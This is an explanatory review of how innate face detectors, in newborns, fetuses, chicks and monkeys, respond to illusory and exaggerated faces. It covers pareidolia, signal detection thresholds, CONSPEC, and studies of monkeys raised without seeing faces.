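# Illusory and exaggerated faces: how innate face detectors are fooled

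## Face detectors and the two ways of fooling them

Face detection is the ability to tell that a face is present, no matter whose it is. A *face detector* is any mechanism, in a brain or a machine, that signals that a face is present. Human adults usually detect a face in less than a tenth of a second. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks turn towards simple face-like patterns, and most phone cameras have software that draws a box around each face in view.

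A face detector could be fooled in two ways. It can respond to something that isn't a face. Many people, for example, see a startled face in an American electrical socket, which has two upright slots above a round hole. It might also respond more strongly to an exaggerated face than to any real one. This may happen with cartoon characters whose eyes are larger than any real eyes, since those eyes seem to be part of their appeal. In *Visual attention and subjective preference in mascot design*, an eye-tracking study, young adults looked longest at the mascots with large eyes and also liked them best. The study compared mascots only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any mascot attracts more attention or liking than a real face.

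Psychologists call the socket effect *face pareidolia*, which means seeing a face in an object or pattern that has none. The word "pareidolia" comes from the Greek *para* (beside, instead of) and *eidōlon* (image), as *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* explains. An *illusory face* is the face that people see in such an object. To study it, experimenters also need a *matched object*, a control picture of the same kind of object in which people see no face. Good matches are possible. In *Have you really seen this illusory face before?*, Kreichman, Brook and colleagues (2026) used 60 photographs of strong illusory faces. On a scale from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"), these averaged 8.35 and the matched objects averaged 0.22.

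### Detection and recognition

Detecting a face is different from recognising it, which means working out whose face it is. Tsao and Livingstone (2008), in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, point out that the two tasks have opposite requirements. Detection depends on what all faces have in common, chiefly two eyes above a nose and a mouth in a rough T, while recognition depends on the small differences between faces. A system that is good at one task should therefore be poor at the other. Tsao and Livingstone propose that detection comes first and acts as a gate, so that the brain uses its resources for identifying people only on things it has already detected as faces.

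Evidence from brain damage partly fits this picture. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, yet they can still tell that a face is there, as Miti, Ciaramidaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Attentional capture by real and illusory faces*. The patient CK was severely impaired at recognising objects but entirely normal at recognising faces, and in a painting of a face made up of vegetables he saw the face but not the vegetables. Tsao and Livingstone infer that face processing branches off early into its own pathway, and they equate this branching with detection. But CK's case is evidence that faces are processed separately from objects, not that detecting a face is separate from recognising one. Tsao and Livingstone also allow that a single set of cells might both detect and recognise faces.

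In *Task-Specific Codes for Face Recognition*, Nestor, Vettel and Tarr (2008) cut photographs of 12 people into 6,600 kinds of rectangular patch. They computed how much each patch helped to tell faces from natural scenes and how much it helped to tell one person from another. The two kinds of information were roughly separable. Volunteers did better with patches that were informative for their task. In a brain scanner, patches useful for detection and patches useful for identification activated partly different brain areas.

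A detector that relies on the common layout of faces must ignore a great deal of detail, so it can mistake an electrical socket for a face. The distinction between this shared layout and the details of individual faces also separates *caricature* from the big-eyed cartoon. A caricature exaggerates a face's differences from the average, which often makes the person easier to recognise. It makes small eyes even smaller, whereas a cartoonist who wants an appealing character enlarges the eyes whoever the character is.

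### Threshold errors and exaggeration errors

Suppose a detector sums up the evidence for a face in a single number and signals "face" whenever that number passes a threshold. A *false alarm* is a response to something outside the class that the detector serves to detect. A high threshold rules out the socket, but also some real faces in bad light. If the threshold is low enough to catch those faces, the detector also responds to the socket, and this kind of false alarm is a threshold error.

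A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Whether a face detector is open to such stimuli depends on how its response changes as a feature grows, especially beyond the *natural range*, the values that the feature takes in real faces. If the response keeps rising with eye size instead of peaking at ordinary sizes and then falling, the strongest response goes to eyes larger than anyone has, which is an exaggeration error. Moving the detector's threshold doesn't prevent this error, because it changes which things count as faces but not which of them draws the strongest response.

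*Face-selective cells* are neurons that fire much more to faces than to other objects. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found that such cells in one area of the monkey brain also respond to the geometry of facial features. Most often they showed *ramp tuning*, a response that keeps rising as a feature grows and reaches its maximum at the extreme tested. But that extreme may still be within the natural range, in which case the ramp does not establish a supernormal response. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* illustrates this with fish that shelter in empty snail shells. The most common pattern was a preference for the extreme, and the most exaggerated replica shells were three standard deviations above the population mean. The researchers still counted those shells as ecologically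 plausible and left the test of supernormal stimuli to future work.

A detector can have one fault without the other. One with a low threshold and a response that peaks at average eye size would respond to electrical sockets, but giant eyes would only weaken its response. Another might respond only to things with skin, hair and a moving mouth, but respond more strongly, without limit, as eye size increases. No socket would set it off, but a living face with enormous eyes would produce a stronger response than any ordinary face. A single picture can cause both errors at once, as when a drawing of a face produces a stronger response than real faces do.

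*Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) uses "supernormal" more loosely, for a bare schematic face of three dark blobs in a triangle, because this pattern triggers detection selectively. In the strict sense, the pattern is supernormal only if it draws a stronger response than a real face. The best-known candidate for exaggeration in human faces is the *baby schema*, the set of infant features (large head, high forehead, big eyes, round cheeks, small nose and mouth) that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed as a trigger of care.

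### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, specifies exactly where a threshold should lie. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a person walking on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps, sees a vague outline ahead, and has to decide whether someone is there. The four possible outcomes are a hit, a miss, a false alarm, and a correct "no".

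The rule for faces follows in two steps. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a face is present, and let *x* be the evidence. Responding "face" risks a false alarm, so its expected cost is the probability that there is no face, given *x*, times the cost of a false alarm. Responding "no face" risks a miss, and its expected cost is the probability that there is a face, given *x*, times the cost of a miss. It pays to respond "face" when the expected cost of doing so is the smaller of the two. Bayes' rule then splits the odds of a face into the odds before looking and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence *x* is if a face is present than if none is. Rearranged, the rule is to respond "face" when

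likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each cost here is how much worse it is to be wrong than right. The threshold rises when faces are rarer, but falls when missing one is worse. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners deal with the same conflict, because bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster.

If *p* = 0.01 and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 × 1/100, or 0.99. Evidence that is equally probable with or without a face is then enough, even though the chance that a face is there remains about 1 in 100. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 99. To compare the two thresholds, suppose that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, with the curve for faces two standard deviations above the curve for everything else, and that 100 of 10,000 glances fall on a face.

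| Threshold on the likelihood ratio | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 84 | 16 | about 1,580 | about 3,200 |
| 99 | 10 | 90 | 5 | about 9,000 |
| None (always "face") | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

With the low threshold, about 95% of the "face" responses are wrong, yet this policy has by far the lowest total losses of the three. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, reaches a similar result for bodily defences such as panic. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal does better on average by fleeing from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises at the 1% threshold. The share over all responses is lower, because animals also flee from noises that are more likely to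 be a lion.

The standard model also helps show where the exaggeration error comes from. With bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises without limit as *x* grows. This is harmless as long as *x* measures the strength of the evidence, but it causes errors if the detector uses eye size as *x*. Real eyes cluster around a typical size, so a pair three times that size is poor evidence of a real face, and an ideal detector would score it lower. A detector that always treats bigger eyes as stronger evidence will misjudge the cartoon wherever its threshold lies.

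Frequent false alarms can come from a low threshold or from poor sensitivity, which is a weak ability to tell faces from other things. Experimenters can estimate the two separately from the rates of hits and false alarms. *Gender differences in face pareidolia* attributes women's greater readiness to see faces in objects to a looser criterion for what counts as a face, with no difference in sensitivity. *Negative mood invites psychotic false perception in dementia* reports a similar earlier suggestion that patients with Lewy body dementia see illusory faces because of a heightened bias towards faces rather than impaired vision.

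Kreichman and colleagues found a related shift in memory. They showed people 160 pictures without mentioning a test, then asked which pictures in a longer series they had seen before. Illusory faces did not consistently help people tell old pictures from new ones, but they made people more willing to answer "seen it", more so when the illusion was stronger. This shift is in the criterion for judging a picture familiar, so it is only indirect evidence about the criterion for judging something a face.

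Many researchers regard false alarms to objects as adaptive; Miti and colleagues describe them as a tendency that limits the risk of missing real faces. The rule shows that such errors can be worthwhile, but not that evolution set the threshold this way. The example assumes the figure of 100, and anyone free to choose how harmful each kind of error is can justify almost any rate of false alarms after the fact. Testing the claim would require an independent estimate of how much missing a face harmed an ancestral infant or monkey. Thresholds may not sit where the rule would put them either, since human observers, according to Landy, are ill-equipped to choose the best criterion when one of the two possibilities is rare. A coarse detector might also respond to sockets simply because a finer one is harder to build.

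### What a response can mean

Most of the evidence about face detectors comes from studies of looking, which can be interpreted in several ways. An *orienting response* is a turn of the eyes or head towards a stimulus. A stimulus is rewarding if an animal will work to get more of it. People turn towards a loud bang, but few would press a button to hear another, so an orienting response doesn't show that a stimulus is rewarding. In the mascot study, looking and liking went together, but the researchers still treat them as distinct measures. Orienting to faces is also not always dependable. When Miti and colleagues had people search for a butterfly in a ring of six pictures, neither a real face nor an illusory one among the other pictures slowed the search.

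The difference between orienting and reward is important for a *hardwired social reward*, a built-in reward signal triggered by social cues such as faces. If faces trigger such a signal, the detector's output would be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters. It would then be subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once it is optimised.

An innate face detector develops without any experience of faces, but a response that appears early in life may instead have been learned early. A three-month-old baby has already seen many faces, so a preference at that age could be innate or learned. Tests soon after birth leave far less room for learning, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite a bias towards faces in human babies only minutes old. Findings of this sort are the basis for CONSPEC, John Morton and Mark Johnson's name for a proposed inborn mechanism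 that turns newborns towards face-like patterns. Supernormal responses don't help to show whether a preference is innate or learned. Ghirlanda and Enquist observe in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that, in both innate and learned behaviour, most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response but certain changes strengthen it.

Finally, experimenters can observe directly that an infant or a monkey looks longer at an illusory face, but they need a further test to show that it sees a face there. Infants may look longer at a picture because it is new to them, or because it is familiar and they have not finished taking it in; *The Development of Attention Systems and Working Memory in Infancy* describes both patterns. High contrast or oddity might also hold their gaze. Human adults can say that they see a face in the socket, but rhesus monkeys cannot. Although illusory faces attract these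 monkeys, Kobylkov and Vallortigara judge that they do not seem to recognise them explicitly as faces.

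## Looking tests in fetuses, newborns and infants

Two kinds of test use newborns' head and eye movements to study their responses to pictures. In a tracking test, an experimenter moves a picture slowly to one side and measures how far the baby's head and eyes follow it. In a preferential-looking test, two pictures appear side by side and the experimenter measures how long the baby looks at each. Both tests measure an orienting response, so they can show that a baby favours one pattern, but they can't show why.

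The first looking tests were tracking studies. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) found that, shortly after birth, babies follow a moving schematic face more than the same features in an arrangement unlike a face, as Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) recount in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*. Johnson and colleagues (1991) found the same preference and reported that it later declines. But Easterbrook and colleagues (1999) failed to replicate it, and in one of their experiments newborns tracked a pair of schematic eyes as well as they tracked a whole schematic face. The preference may depend on what the experimenter measures, since Maurer and Young (1983) found it in babies' eye movements but not in their head turns.

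In Turati and colleagues' preferential-looking test, each baby sat on an experimenter's lap about 30 cm from two screens. A flickering red light between the screens drew the baby's gaze to the middle. The two pictures then appeared and stayed on until the baby looked away for more than ten seconds. In a second trial the pictures swapped sides, so that a habit of looking left would not be mistaken for a preference for one picture. Two coders timed the looks from video without knowing which picture was on which side. Newborns are difficult to test, and the researchers excluded 27 of the 73 babies they recruited for three experiments, mostly because of crying, fussing or drowsiness.

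### CONSPEC and CONLERN

Morton and Johnson explained the early preference with a theory of two mechanisms. The inborn one, CONSPEC, contains information about what members of one's own species look like. Three dark blobs, placed like two eyes and a mouth inside a face-sized outline, might be enough to trigger it. CONLERN, a later system, learns about faces from experience. CONSPEC needs only to keep the baby's gaze on faces often enough for CONLERN to learn from them. They placed CONSPEC in a primitive route below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and expected the cortex to take over gradually.

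The older sensory hypothesis, which holds that faces are not special to newborns, predicted infants' preferences for many patterns but failed for faces. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns that differ in width, direction and contrast. The picture's amplitude spectrum gives the strength of each striped pattern, and its phase spectrum gives the position of the stripes. According to the hypothesis, babies look longest at the picture whose strongest stripes are the ones their immature eyes see best, regardless of where the stripes are. Rotating a picture by half a turn changes its phase spectrum but not its amplitude spectrum, so a baby who prefers an upright face to the same face upside down must be responding to the arrangement of its parts.

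### The top-heavy account

A face-like arrangement may attract newborns because it is top-heavy, rather than because it resembles a face. An upright face has two eyes above one mouth, so it has more elements in its upper half than in its lower half. Simion and colleagues showed babies between one and four days old pairs of patterns made of five black squares inside a square outline. None looked like a face, yet the babies preferred whichever version had more squares near the top.

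Turati and colleagues then tested the two explanations against each other, using three black squares inside a white, head-shaped outline. The babies were about one to three and a half days old.

| First pattern | Second pattern | Mean looking time, first and second | Babies who looked longer at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, two squares above one | Lopsided, one square above two | 54 s and 38 s | 13 of 16 |
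| Face-like triangle | Lopsided, two squares above one | 41 s and 35 s (not a significant difference) | 9 of 15 |
| Upside-down triangle, high in the outline | Face-like triangle, low in the outline | 44 s and 23 s | 12 of 15 |

The babies preferred a top-heavy pattern that wasn't a face, and they looked almost twice as long at an upside-down triangle near the top of the head as at a face-like triangle near the bottom. This is strong evidence that the height of the squares matters. The comparison between the face-like triangle and the lopsided pattern is weaker evidence because it depends on finding no difference. With only 15 babies, the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference, and the averages were higher for the face-like triangle. In the last pair, the face-like triangle put the eyes and mouth in the chin, so an inborn template that specified where the eyes belong might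 also explain why the babies looked at it less.

Turati and colleagues consider ways CONSPEC could still be correct. Its template might be loose enough to accept any pattern with more elements at the top, but it is hard to see how it would accept the five-square patterns, which looked nothing like faces. Or the template might be strict but sometimes outweighed by other preferences. Johnson and Morton had already found that newborns tracked a checkerboard further than the face-like pattern. Turati and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that newborns like top-heavy patterns in general and faces happen to be top-heavy.

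The mechanism behind such a bias is unclear, because opposite assumptions about newborn vision could each explain it. Newborns may see better in the upper part of their visual field, so that elements there stand out. Turati and colleagues also consider that newborns may see worse there and like symmetry, so that extra elements at the top would make a picture look balanced.

### Dark eyes on a lighter face

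Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, noticed that every earlier study with schematic faces had used dark blobs on a light background. Light blobs on a dark background should work at least as well if babies simply like a top-heavy arrangement, but should fail if the bias serves to find faces, because light from above leaves the eye sockets and mouth darker than the rest of a face.

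Farroni and colleagues tested 105 newborns between 13 and 168 hours old. With black squares on a white head shape, babies looked longer at the upright arrangement than at the inverted one. With white squares on a black head shape, they showed no preference, even when the researchers changed the white surroundings to grey. The preference returned when the researchers put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil in the white of an eye. Babies then looked at the upright pattern about 17 times on average, compared with 12 for the inverted one.

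The same difference was larger with photographs. Of 16 babies who saw a woman's face with the features either upright or inverted, 15 looked longer at the upright version. With a photographic negative, only 9 of 15 did. Another group of newborns looked longer at a face lit from above than at the same face lit from below.

These results count against a pure top-heavy bias, but they leave two explanations for why dark areas are needed. The bias might pick out faces under ordinary overhead light, or it might pick out eyes that are looking at the baby, since people judge gaze direction from a dark iris against a light background. The first explanation correctly predicted the new preference for the face lit from above, and the second correctly predicted the one for the white squares with "pupils". Farroni and colleagues point out that a single mechanism could do both, finding faces at a distance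 and eyes close up.

The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* argues that the lack of a preference for the reversed patterns is inconclusive. Reversing the contrast might make any pattern harder to separate from its background, because people tend to see black regions as figures. The result with the small black squares partly addresses this objection, since babies could evidently make out an arrangement on a dark head once it had dark elements. Settling the matter would require testing whether reversed contrast also disrupts newborns' preferences among non-face patterns.

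The contrast effect persists in adults. In *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* (2011), Stein, Peelen and Sterzer hid pictures of faces from adults by showing one eye a pattern that suppressed what the other eye saw. They timed how long each face took to reach awareness. Upright faces reached it faster than inverted ones, and the size of this advantage depended strongly on contrast and on the direction of the light.

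Farroni and colleagues also argue that part of the dispute over CONSPEC is misplaced. Researchers can't settle it by finding which pattern newborns prefer, because they have no independent standard for which of two patterns is more like a face, and adult intuition may mislead them. On their view, a bias counts as a face detector if it draws babies to faces well enough in their usual surroundings. A crude preference for dark patches in the upper part of a light, bounded surface would be enough if few other things near a newborn had this pattern.

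Three squares can fool newborns' crude bias toward face-like patterns in an experiment, but the bias might almost never go wrong in their everyday surroundings. Farroni and colleagues base this argument on the general look of faces and objects. They did not record what newborns see and count how often the bias would pick out something other than a face.

### A brain response to the face-like pattern

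Looking times also cannot show whether a newborn's brain responds differently to the face-like triangle when the baby looks at it no longer than at other patterns. Buiatti and colleagues (2019) tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They showed babies under 96 hours old an upright face-like pattern, an inverted one and a scrambled one that was equally top-heavy. They presented each pattern at a steady rhythm and measured how strongly brain activity followed that rhythm, a technique called frequency tagging. According to Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *At First Sight*, the response was stronger to the upright face-like pattern than to the inverted pattern or the top-heavy scrambled one.

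This is the best evidence that the newborn brain distinguishes a face-like layout from top-heaviness alone. It doesn't contradict Turati and colleagues' findings, since a stronger brain response doesn't necessarily make a baby look longer. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes how Buiatti and colleagues traced the signal partly to the cortex, including the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces in adults. This complicates the idea that only structures below the cortex respond to faces at birth.

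It also doesn't show that the response is innate, because babies of this age may have spent several days looking at faces. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* reports that parts of the newborn cortex responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm. The response to the face increased with the babies' age in hours, so a little face-to-face contact may already have had an effect.

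### Tests before birth

Turati and colleagues made the same concession about the babies they tested, who had one to four days of visual experience. Researchers can rule out that experience by raising animals that never see faces, or by testing human fetuses.

Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, shone three dots of red laser light through the abdomens of pregnant women. The 39 fetuses in the final sample were at 33 to 36 weeks of gestation. The experimenter moved the light sideways, away from the centre of the fetus's view, for five seconds at a time, five times with the dots in a face-like triangle and five times with the triangle inverted. Coders counted head turns on ultrasound recordings without knowing which way up the triangle was. On average, fetuses turned towards the face-like triangle 1.14 times and towards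 the inverted one 0.52 times.

Reid and colleagues concluded that the preference for face-like patterns does not depend on experience after birth. They left open whether it is innate or patterned light in the womb helps trigger it.

Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018) challenged the study's methods and analysis in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*. The Daily Beast's *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong* sets out their objections. The light may have been too dim for some fetuses to see, and nobody had checked whether their eyes were open. Tissue scatters light, so the three dots may have reached the fetus as a single blob. Finally, only 21 of the 39 fetuses turned more often towards the face-like triangle than towards the inverted one.

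Reid and colleagues' published figures give some support to the worry about scattering. By their formula, a dot 2 mm wide spreads to about 12 mm after passing through 30 mm of tissue, and the dots, which were 15 mm apart, would begin to merge behind about 37 mm. The thickest tissue in the sample measured almost 70 mm. The count of 21 is less damaging than it sounds, because fetuses who turned so rarely must often have turned equally often toward both triangles, which is not a preference for the inverted one. But the count does show that the average difference was not consistent across individuals.

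In *Response to Scheel et al* (2018), Reid, Dunn and colleagues stood by their findings. They argued that even a blurred triangle remains top-heavy or bottom-heavy, and Reid told The Daily Beast that fetuses could not have responded differently to the two triangles without seeing them. This argument holds only if the difference is real and the light caused it. The psychologist Michael Frank, who was not involved in the dispute, wanted a comparison with no light to show how often fetuses turn their heads anyway. The experimenter moving the light also knew which triangle it showed. In *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?*, Neuroskeptic wondered whether uneven pressure on the abdomen might have affected the result. Reid thought this unlikely, because extra pressure should make a fetus move more in general rather than turn towards the light.

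The fetuses saw bright dots on a dark background, but newborns tested by Farroni and colleagues showed no preference with that contrast. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model of the fetal visual system that responds most selectively to white dots on black. If the model is right, the preference must change around birth, which would make the fetal result poor evidence for the newborn bias.

Donovan, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Fetal eye movements in response to a visual stimulus*, later examined 94 scans and found that the light set off both head and eye movements. This makes it more likely that fetuses detect the light, though not that they see its shape. Ronga and colleagues, a separate group in Turin, then used eye movements to test for the preference at 26, 31 and 37 weeks. They built a light source like Reid's, and doctors judged from ultrasound recordings whether the lens of the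 eye had moved in each trial. Among 17 fetuses at 37 weeks, the eyes moved in 66% of trials with the face-like triangle and 52% with the inverted one. Across all three ages the figures were 52% and 36%, with no sign that the difference depended on age.

The Turin study supports Reid's result with a different measure, but it also has weaknesses. Of 60 fetuses recruited, only 26 entered the comparison between ages, with eight or nine in each group. Since each triangle appeared five times, the difference at 37 weeks amounts to less than one extra trial with an eye movement per fetus. Ronga and colleagues could not tell whether the fetuses looked towards the light, so they recorded only whether their eyes moved. The person holding the light again knew which triangle it showed. Ronga and colleagues also found that at 26 weeks the preference was stronger in fetuses with a larger thalamus, a relay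 station for visual signals. That correlation comes from nine fetuses and one of several brain measures, so it is only a lead for further research.

Neither study included a top-heavy pattern that was not a face, as the Turin group acknowledges in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight*. The only published hint on this point comes from Reissland and colleagues (2020), who tested nine fetuses and found more head turns towards face-like lights than towards other patterns, whether or not the face-like lights were top-heavy. *Fetal reactions to face-like and non-face-like light stimuli*, a student project by Brownbridge (2025), found no significant differences, but with only five fetuses it was unlikely to detect any. The fetal results make a preference before birth plausible, but they don't yet show that it is a preference for a face-like layout.

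### The preference fades and returns

The preference fades in the first weeks of life, whereas it should become clearer if CONSPEC simply grew stronger with age. Turati and colleagues cite several studies in which it had disappeared by six weeks. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* found that most studies with still pictures report no preference between one and three months, and that a consistent preference for faces appears after three and a half months.

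Belteki, Hessels and colleagues (2025) tested 1,585 infants aged four to seven months. At every age, the infants looked at faces first more often than at other items, looked at them for longer and returned to them more often. All three tendencies were stronger in older infants, and differences in recording quality did not explain the age difference.

The two-part theory predicts the dip in the middle, since it holds that the newborn's reflex weakens before learned knowledge of faces takes over. But the tests could account for part of the dip. Very young infants vary widely in how alert they are, which can hide a real preference, and in one study two-month-olds did prefer faces when the pictures stayed up for 40 seconds or more. Brain recordings haven't resolved this either. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes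 earlier findings for this age as mixed, particularly when the pictures are shown in rapid succession.

Turati and colleagues suggested testing the top-heavy account by checking whether the preference for top-heavy patterns fades along with the preference for face-like ones, as it should if one mechanism produces both. *Face Processing in Early Development* reports that studies of three-month-olds found no consistent top-heavy bias. This is compatible with a single mechanism but doesn't establish one, because two separate biases could both be gone by three months. A more informative study would follow the same babies through their first weeks to see whether the two preferences fade together.

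### Looking for a mouth

A looking preference alone doesn't show that an infant sees a face. In *Pareidolia in Infants*, Kato and Mugitani (2015) looked for a response that would make sense only if the infant took a pattern for a face. They relied on the mouth being the part of a face that makes sounds. By six months, infants look more at a person's mouth when the person is talking to them than when the person is only smiling.

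The picture was an outline with four blobs in a diamond. The left and right blobs could serve as eyes and the bottom one as a mouth. The top one was a distraction and also kept the picture from being top-heavy. Infants saw the picture for 15 seconds in silence, and for another 15 seconds while a plain tone sounded on and off. Kato and Mugitani chose a tone because a voice might itself have suggested a face. The loudspeakers were behind the screen, and adults could not tell which blob the sound came from. An eye tracker measured how each infant's looking shifted between the blobs when the tone began.

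When the picture was upright, the 10- and 12-month-olds shifted their gaze towards the bottom blob after the tone. When the picture was upside down, the tone caused no significant shift towards the same blob, which was now at the top. The eight-month-olds showed no significant change in either orientation.

This is better evidence that infants see a face than a looking preference is, because the result depends on what they know about faces. Nothing about the bottom blob itself marked it as a mouth, so infants could pick it out as the likely source of a sound only from its place in the whole arrangement. The upside-down picture also rules out some simpler explanations, such as that a tone just makes infants look down. If it did, they would have looked more at whichever blob was lowest on the screen, and they did not.

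Each age group in the experiment had only 14 or 16 infants. The upside-down picture always came first, so infants had been in the experiment longer when they saw the upright one. Kato and Mugitani chose this order so that seeing a face in the upright picture would not influence how infants looked at the inverted one. The change in the 12-month-olds' looking at the inverted picture was also close to significant. The older groups showed the effect and the youngest did not, but Kato and Mugitani report no direct test of whether the effect differed between ages, so eight to ten months is a rough estimate of when the ability appears.

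The age at which infants see illusory faces may also depend on the picture. Kato and Mugitani cite a study in which infants of seven to eight months perceived faces in the paintings of Giuseppe Arcimboldo, who built portraits out of fruit and vegetables. Those paintings have roughly the colours and shapes of a real face, whereas the four blobs share only its arrangement. Kato and Mugitani conclude that the behaviour they observed in older infants probably differs from the newborn's preference. If so, a newborn's turn towards three dark blobs would be a false alarm by a crude detector, and an infant would start to treat one of the blobs as a mouth only months later.

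## Is the detector innate? Animals raised without faces and the midbrain route

Tests on newborns can't settle whether the preference for face-like patterns is innate. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011), a study of chicks and human newborns by Orsola Rosa-Salva, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues, points out that most babies in such experiments were more than a few hours old, so they could have learned the preference very rapidly after birth. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of how the visual brain develops, cites evidence that a newborn's preference for its mother's face depends on how much it has seen of her. A baby who can learn one person's features so early might also learn the general layout of a face.

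Babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes see no patterned light until surgeons remove the clouded lenses and the babies receive strong contact lenses. In *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation*, Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues (2013) tested seven such infants, aged 5 to 25 weeks, within an hour of their first focused view of the world. Four preferred three squares arranged like a face to the same arrangement upside down, one preferred the inverted version and two had no preference. None of the normally sighted babies of the same ages preferred the face-like pattern.

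These infants had gone weeks without a clear view of a face, so the result is weak evidence for an innate preference. If five babies chose at random, at least four would choose the face-like pattern almost one time in five. The infants also spent a week or two with blurred vision between surgery and getting contact lenses. Mondloch and colleagues add that none of the three patients they retested after three to six weeks still had the preference. But none of those three had shown it on the first day, so the retests don't show that experience makes it fade.

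Experimenters have far more control over an animal's early life than over a baby's, and can keep the animal from seeing faces while letting it see everything else. If the animal then prefers faces the first time it sees them, it can't have learned the preference from faces. If it doesn't prefer them, the result is harder to interpret, because brain circuits can deteriorate without their normal input. The animal may never have had a face detector, or it may have had one at birth and lost it.

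### Monkeys raised without faces

Two experiments with monkeys gave apparently opposite results. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. According to Mondloch and colleagues, they lived in visually rich surroundings with caregivers who wore hoods. When they first saw photographs of faces, they preferred human and monkey faces equally, and both over objects. They could also tell apart individual faces of either species. For the next month, six monkeys saw human faces and four saw monkey faces. Each group came to prefer the kind of face it had seen and had great difficulty telling apart faces of the other kind.

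Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, hand-raised three rhesus monkeys while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and daily play with the staff, and they could hear and smell other monkeys beyond a curtain. The researchers scanned them and four normally raised monkeys with functional MRI, which maps brain activity through changes in blood supply. They were looking for *face patches*, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to objects.

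Face patches normally emerge over a monkey's first five or six months, and all the normally raised monkeys had them by 200 days. The deprived monkeys' responses to faces were weak and inconsistent, or not statistically significant. Their visual systems were otherwise close to normal. They had the usual regions for bodies and scenes, and their hand-selective regions were larger on average than those of the normally raised monkeys.

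The monkeys also looked freely at photographs, which the deprived group first saw at 90 days. In the 19 pictures that prominently showed both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

| | Japanese macaques (2008) | Rhesus macaques (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys raised without faces | 10 | 3 |
| Time without faces | 6 to 24 months | About a year, apart from brief test sessions |
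| First looking test with faces | At the end of the deprivation | At 90 days |
| Main alternative to a face | An object | A hand |
| Looking preference | Faces | Hands |
| Brain scans | None | No normal face patches |

Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces, and they explain face patches without an inborn template. At birth the visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field, with central vision along one strip and the periphery on either side. An infant finds that faces are reliably rewarding, so it looks straight at them. Images of faces keep falling on central vision, and the repeated activity strengthens connections in that strip until parts of it respond selectively to faces. To explain what first draws the infant's gaze to faces, Arcaro and colleagues suggest a general attraction to movement, living things and certain simple shapes.

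*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that when people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces by touch, they had face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area. This finding is hard to reconcile with the part of this account that relies on central vision. But the participants may well have touched real faces before, so it doesn't show that a face area can develop without any experience of faces.

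### Can both monkey results be right?

Arcaro and colleagues deal with the conflict by disputing Sugita's statistics. They point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference was significant only in the control monkeys. The same was true of telling faces apart. This weakens Sugita's conclusion considerably, though a non-significant preference in ten animals is poor evidence that they had no preference.

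The results also depend on what else the monkeys could look at. People had fed, held and played with Arcaro's monkeys by hand every day. A weak inborn attraction to faces could be enough to make a monkey prefer a face to an unfamiliar object but not to a hand, in which case both results would be correct.

The two species might differ too, but *Face processing in animal models* describes work with three-week-old rhesus monkeys raised without faces that also supports an early, coarse representation of faces. Perhaps the rhesus monkeys' preference had faded by 90 days, much as it fades in human babies by about six weeks. But Sugita's monkeys went without faces for much longer and apparently still preferred them, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

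An animal could turn towards faces without having face patches, so the missing patches are a separate matter. Normally raised monkeys look at faces before they develop the patches. Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* that seeing faces may be necessary to maintain face selectivity rather than to create it. They add that MRI is probably too coarse to detect a few scattered face-selective cells, which earlier researchers found in infant monkeys by recording from single neurons.

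Arcaro's laboratory later reported, in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, that the deprived monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces. This suggests a critical period, either for building the regions or for preserving them. Arcaro and colleagues object that an inborn face region that vanishes without experience is almost impossible to distinguish from a learned one. This is a fair objection to long deprivation experiments, but testing animals much sooner would address it.

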